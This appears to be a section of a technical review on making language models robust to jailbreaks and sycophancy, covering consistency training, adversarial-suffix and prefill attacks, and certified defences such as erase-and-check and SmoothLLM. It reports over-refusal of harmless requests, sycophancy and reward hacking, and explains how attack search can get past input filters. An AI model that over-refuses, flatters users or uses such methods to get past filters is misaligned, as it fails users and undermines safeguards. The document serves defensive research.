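BCT blocked far more jailbreaks than ACT, but it made Gemini 2.5 Flash refuse more than a quarter of the harmless requests, up from about 2%. On XSTest, another set of harmless requests that look harmful, the share that Flash answered fell from 89.5% to 77.9%. The two sets contain only 105 and 86 requests and are deliberately atypical, so they are a poor guide to how often Flash would wrongly refuse ordinary users.

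The training data probably contributed to these refusals. Every pair taught the model to keep refusing, and none taught it to keep answering a harmless request wrapped in suspicious text. A consistency requirement for refusals should cover both cases. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding suitable harmless examples would solve the problem, but they didn't test this.

A prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash served as the judge in these tests. On a sample chosen to be difficult, Irpan and colleagues agreed with 91% of its verdicts on harmful replies and 79% of its verdicts on refusals of harmless requests. A difference of a few points in a cell's second figure could therefore come from the judge's errors.

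### When the clean reply is already bad

Consistency training uses the model's own behavior on the clean prompt as the target. If the model gets a plain question wrong, BCT teaches it to repeat the mistake when a user adds a cue, just as a classifier's predictions can be stable but wrong. Irpan and colleagues warn that the method could make a model consistently unsafe, so they removed every training pair in which the model's reply to the clean prompt was unsafe.

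Africa and Mani tested what happens without this safeguard. They fine-tuned open-weight models to misbehave in specific ways and then applied consistency training. The models trained to be sycophantic confirmed users' wrong answers to problems about greatest common divisors. ACT increased this sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average and reduced it in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT increased it by 10.0 points on average and reduced it in 7 of 20 runs, a result that could be due to chance.

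Africa and Mani attribute the difference from Irpan and colleagues' results to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues started from normally trained models, whose clean replies were mostly good, while the sycophantic models often misbehaved in their clean replies too. This explanation doesn't fully fit Africa and Mani's sample pair, in which the clean prompt is a request for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no opinion to agree with.

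Reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in how its work is scored, fell by 55.2 points with ACT and 48.5 with BCT, so training did not preserve every fault. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses behaviour that varies with small changes to the prompt and strengthens behaviour that doesn't. But fine-tuning models on their own most likely replies, with no consistency step, also reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points, so some of the effect may come simply from training on self-generated text. Because it is hard to predict whether consistency training will strengthen or suppress a behaviour, a developer should measure behaviour on clean prompts before and after training.

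### Later results on how to train

BCT generates its target replies once, before training starts. Han and colleagues propose on-policy consistency training, in which the model writes a new reply to the wrapped prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the clean prompt and scores each token y_t of that reply. Training reduces the gap

log Pr_model[ y_t | wrapped prompt, earlier tokens ] − log Pr_copy[ y_t | clean prompt, earlier tokens ].

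If the model gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the copy gives it 0.1, the gap in log probability is log 8, or about 2.1, and training makes that token less likely. Training therefore corrects the model's own mistakes instead of teaching it to reproduce a fixed text.

Across three models, the sycophancy rate averaged 15.4% before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after on-policy training. The biased reasoning rate fell to between 1% and 3%, so most of the remaining 8.1% is probably ordinary mistakes. The test used 60 templates for the user's suggestion and 2,000 questions that were not in the training data.

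The comparison on jailbreaks is less clear. Han and colleagues trained a separate attacking model against each defended model, and on-policy training kept the attacker's success rate near zero. For BCT, the paper's abstract reports an average defence success rate of 87%, but its results section reports an average attack success rate of 5%, which would imply a defence success rate of 95%. The advantage of on-policy training under this attack could therefore be about 4 or about 12 percentage points.

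Han and colleagues also found much more damage from BCT than Irpan and colleagues did. After BCT on jailbreaks, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b scored below 10% on three tests of general ability. Training length may explain part of the difference, since Han and colleagues trained this model for nine passes over pairs built from only 100 harmful requests, while Irpan and colleagues trained for one pass through their data.

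In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) compare four places to enforce consistency: the output (BCT), the residual stream (ACT), the attention weights (how much each token draws on the others), and the values inside the layers between the attention steps. They confirm Irpan and colleagues' finding that BCT changes a model differently from methods that match internal values. On sycophancy, matching attention weights worked best in one test and ACT worked best in another, and both beat BCT.

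Their results on jailbreaks contradict the earlier ones. Averaged over five models, matching attention weights reduced jailbreaks most, and ACT did about as well. On Gemma 3 27B, training with BCT on jailbreaks changed the attack success rate on ClearHarm from 49% to 51%. Irpan and colleagues had used BCT to reduce it from 76.4% to 11.0% on the same base model. The two teams used different training set-ups, so BCT's success against jailbreaks seems to depend heavily on details that nobody has yet isolated.

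BCT did much better when the failure developed during a reply or conversation. In one such attack, the adversary writes the opening words of the model's reply. BCT reduced the extra compliance this caused to zero, while the other methods had almost nothing to train on, because the two prompts were identical up to that point. BCT also stopped a model from producing distressed replies after users repeatedly rejected its work. But the model trained to stay calm and keep engaging became easier to jailbreak, with an attack success rate of 87% instead of 49%. Improving consistency for one set of wrappers can therefore reduce it for another, so a tester should rerun all the tests after each round of training.

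### Testing with stronger attacks

Testing with a fixed list of wrappers measures consistency only on those wrappers. To look for the worst case, a tester needs an attack, but gradient methods work less well on text because tokens can't change by small amounts. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* reports that people still found jailbreaks more successfully than automated attacks did.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows that two mistakes in an automated attack can make a vulnerable system look robust. The attack searches for a string to append to a harmful request. Against a model protected by an input filter, it succeeded on 88.0% of requests within 100 steps when the search included the filter. It succeeded on only 8.0% when the search left out the filter, and on 9.3% when the test split the string into different tokens from those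 used in the search.

With up to 500 steps, the attack reduced the refusal rates of three models to between 0% and 2% under four defences without randomness. Refusal rates stayed between 62% and 88% under defences that randomly alter the prompt. Chen and colleagues believe the randomness mostly hampers the attack's search, so these figures probably overstate robustness.

Some successful strings also change the correct verdict. With 20 tokens, an adversary can add an instruction to refuse and explain the danger. The request is then harmless, so a correct safety detector should accept it. As with the hand-altered digits, the perturbation set is large enough to include inputs whose true label has changed.

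### Which edits the guarantees cover

Published guarantees cover much narrower changes than the wrappers above. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) protects a filter against text appended to a harmful request. The system checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, and so on until it has removed d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the appended text has at most d tokens, one of these versions is the original request, so the system rejects the extended prompt whenever the filter flags the original. This guarantee doesn't cover rewording the request. The method also increases false alarms, because every shortened version of a harmless prompt must pass the filter too.

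A majority vote would certify only against shorter adversarial strings. With d = 20 there are 21 versions, and an appended string of 11 tokens leaves some adversarial text in 11 of them, enough to decide the vote. The paper proves a general upper bound on what randomised smoothing can certify.

SmoothLLM applies the idea of voting to a model's replies. It randomly changes some characters in each of N copies of the prompt and follows the majority. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formal guarantee. If each altered copy defeats the attack with probability α, the probability that at least half of them do is

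Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2, rounded up, to N.

For α = 0.8 and N = 10, this is 99.4%. Calculating α requires assuming that changing k or more characters of the appended string always makes the attack fail. The guarantee therefore covers only attacks with this weakness, whatever their length. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that the assumption rarely holds, since success rates decline gradually as more characters change. It instead assumes that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes. This is more realistic, but ε comes from known attacks, and a new attack might still succeed after more changes.

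Chen and colleagues certify a safety detector against token substitutions without assuming anything about the attack. In one version, the system hides each token with probability β before the detector reads the prompt. If an adversary replaces d tokens, all of them are hidden with probability β^d, and the detector then can't tell the two prompts apart. If it flags the original harmful prompt with probability p, it flags the altered one with probability at least

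p − (1 − β^d).

For p = 0.95 and β = 0.9, this bound is 0.54 for five substitutions and 0.48 for six, so a threshold of 0.5 certifies up to five substitutions. With β = 0.9, the detector must work with only a tenth of the text visible, which makes a high p hard to achieve.

Their main results come from a version that replaces tokens at random instead of hiding them. On a standard set of harmful requests, a detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 token substitutions anywhere in the prompt. A detector based on Llama 3 8B reached 6.41, counting only substitutions within a fixed, padded region at the end. Inserting a word near the beginning shifts every later token, so one insertion can count as many substitutions. The certificate also covers only whether the detector flags the prompt. Chen and colleagues define a version for generated text, in which a judge decides whether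 each reply is safe, but consider it difficult to certify in practice.

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) extends guarantees to conversations. If each turn stays safe with probability at least p, whatever happened in the earlier turns, then all k turns stay safe with probability at least p^k. For p = 0.95, this bound falls to about 60% after 10 turns and 36% after 20.

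Liu and colleagues propose to replace p with β, the lowest probability that a turn stays safe and keeps most of the conversation's distance from unsafe states. They present β^k as an improvement when β exceeds p. But β can't exceed p under their definitions, because any turn that meets both conditions also meets the weaker condition of staying safe. They also estimate β from samples, which can't establish a minimum over all possible conversations.

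In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the adversary can change up to five characters in each user message, measured from a fixed reference message. They state that the formal guarantee doesn't cover attacks that gradually steer a conversation through the meaning of its messages. When they tested such attacks on six models, the models stayed safe at rates above the computed bound, but this is evidence only about the attacks they tested.
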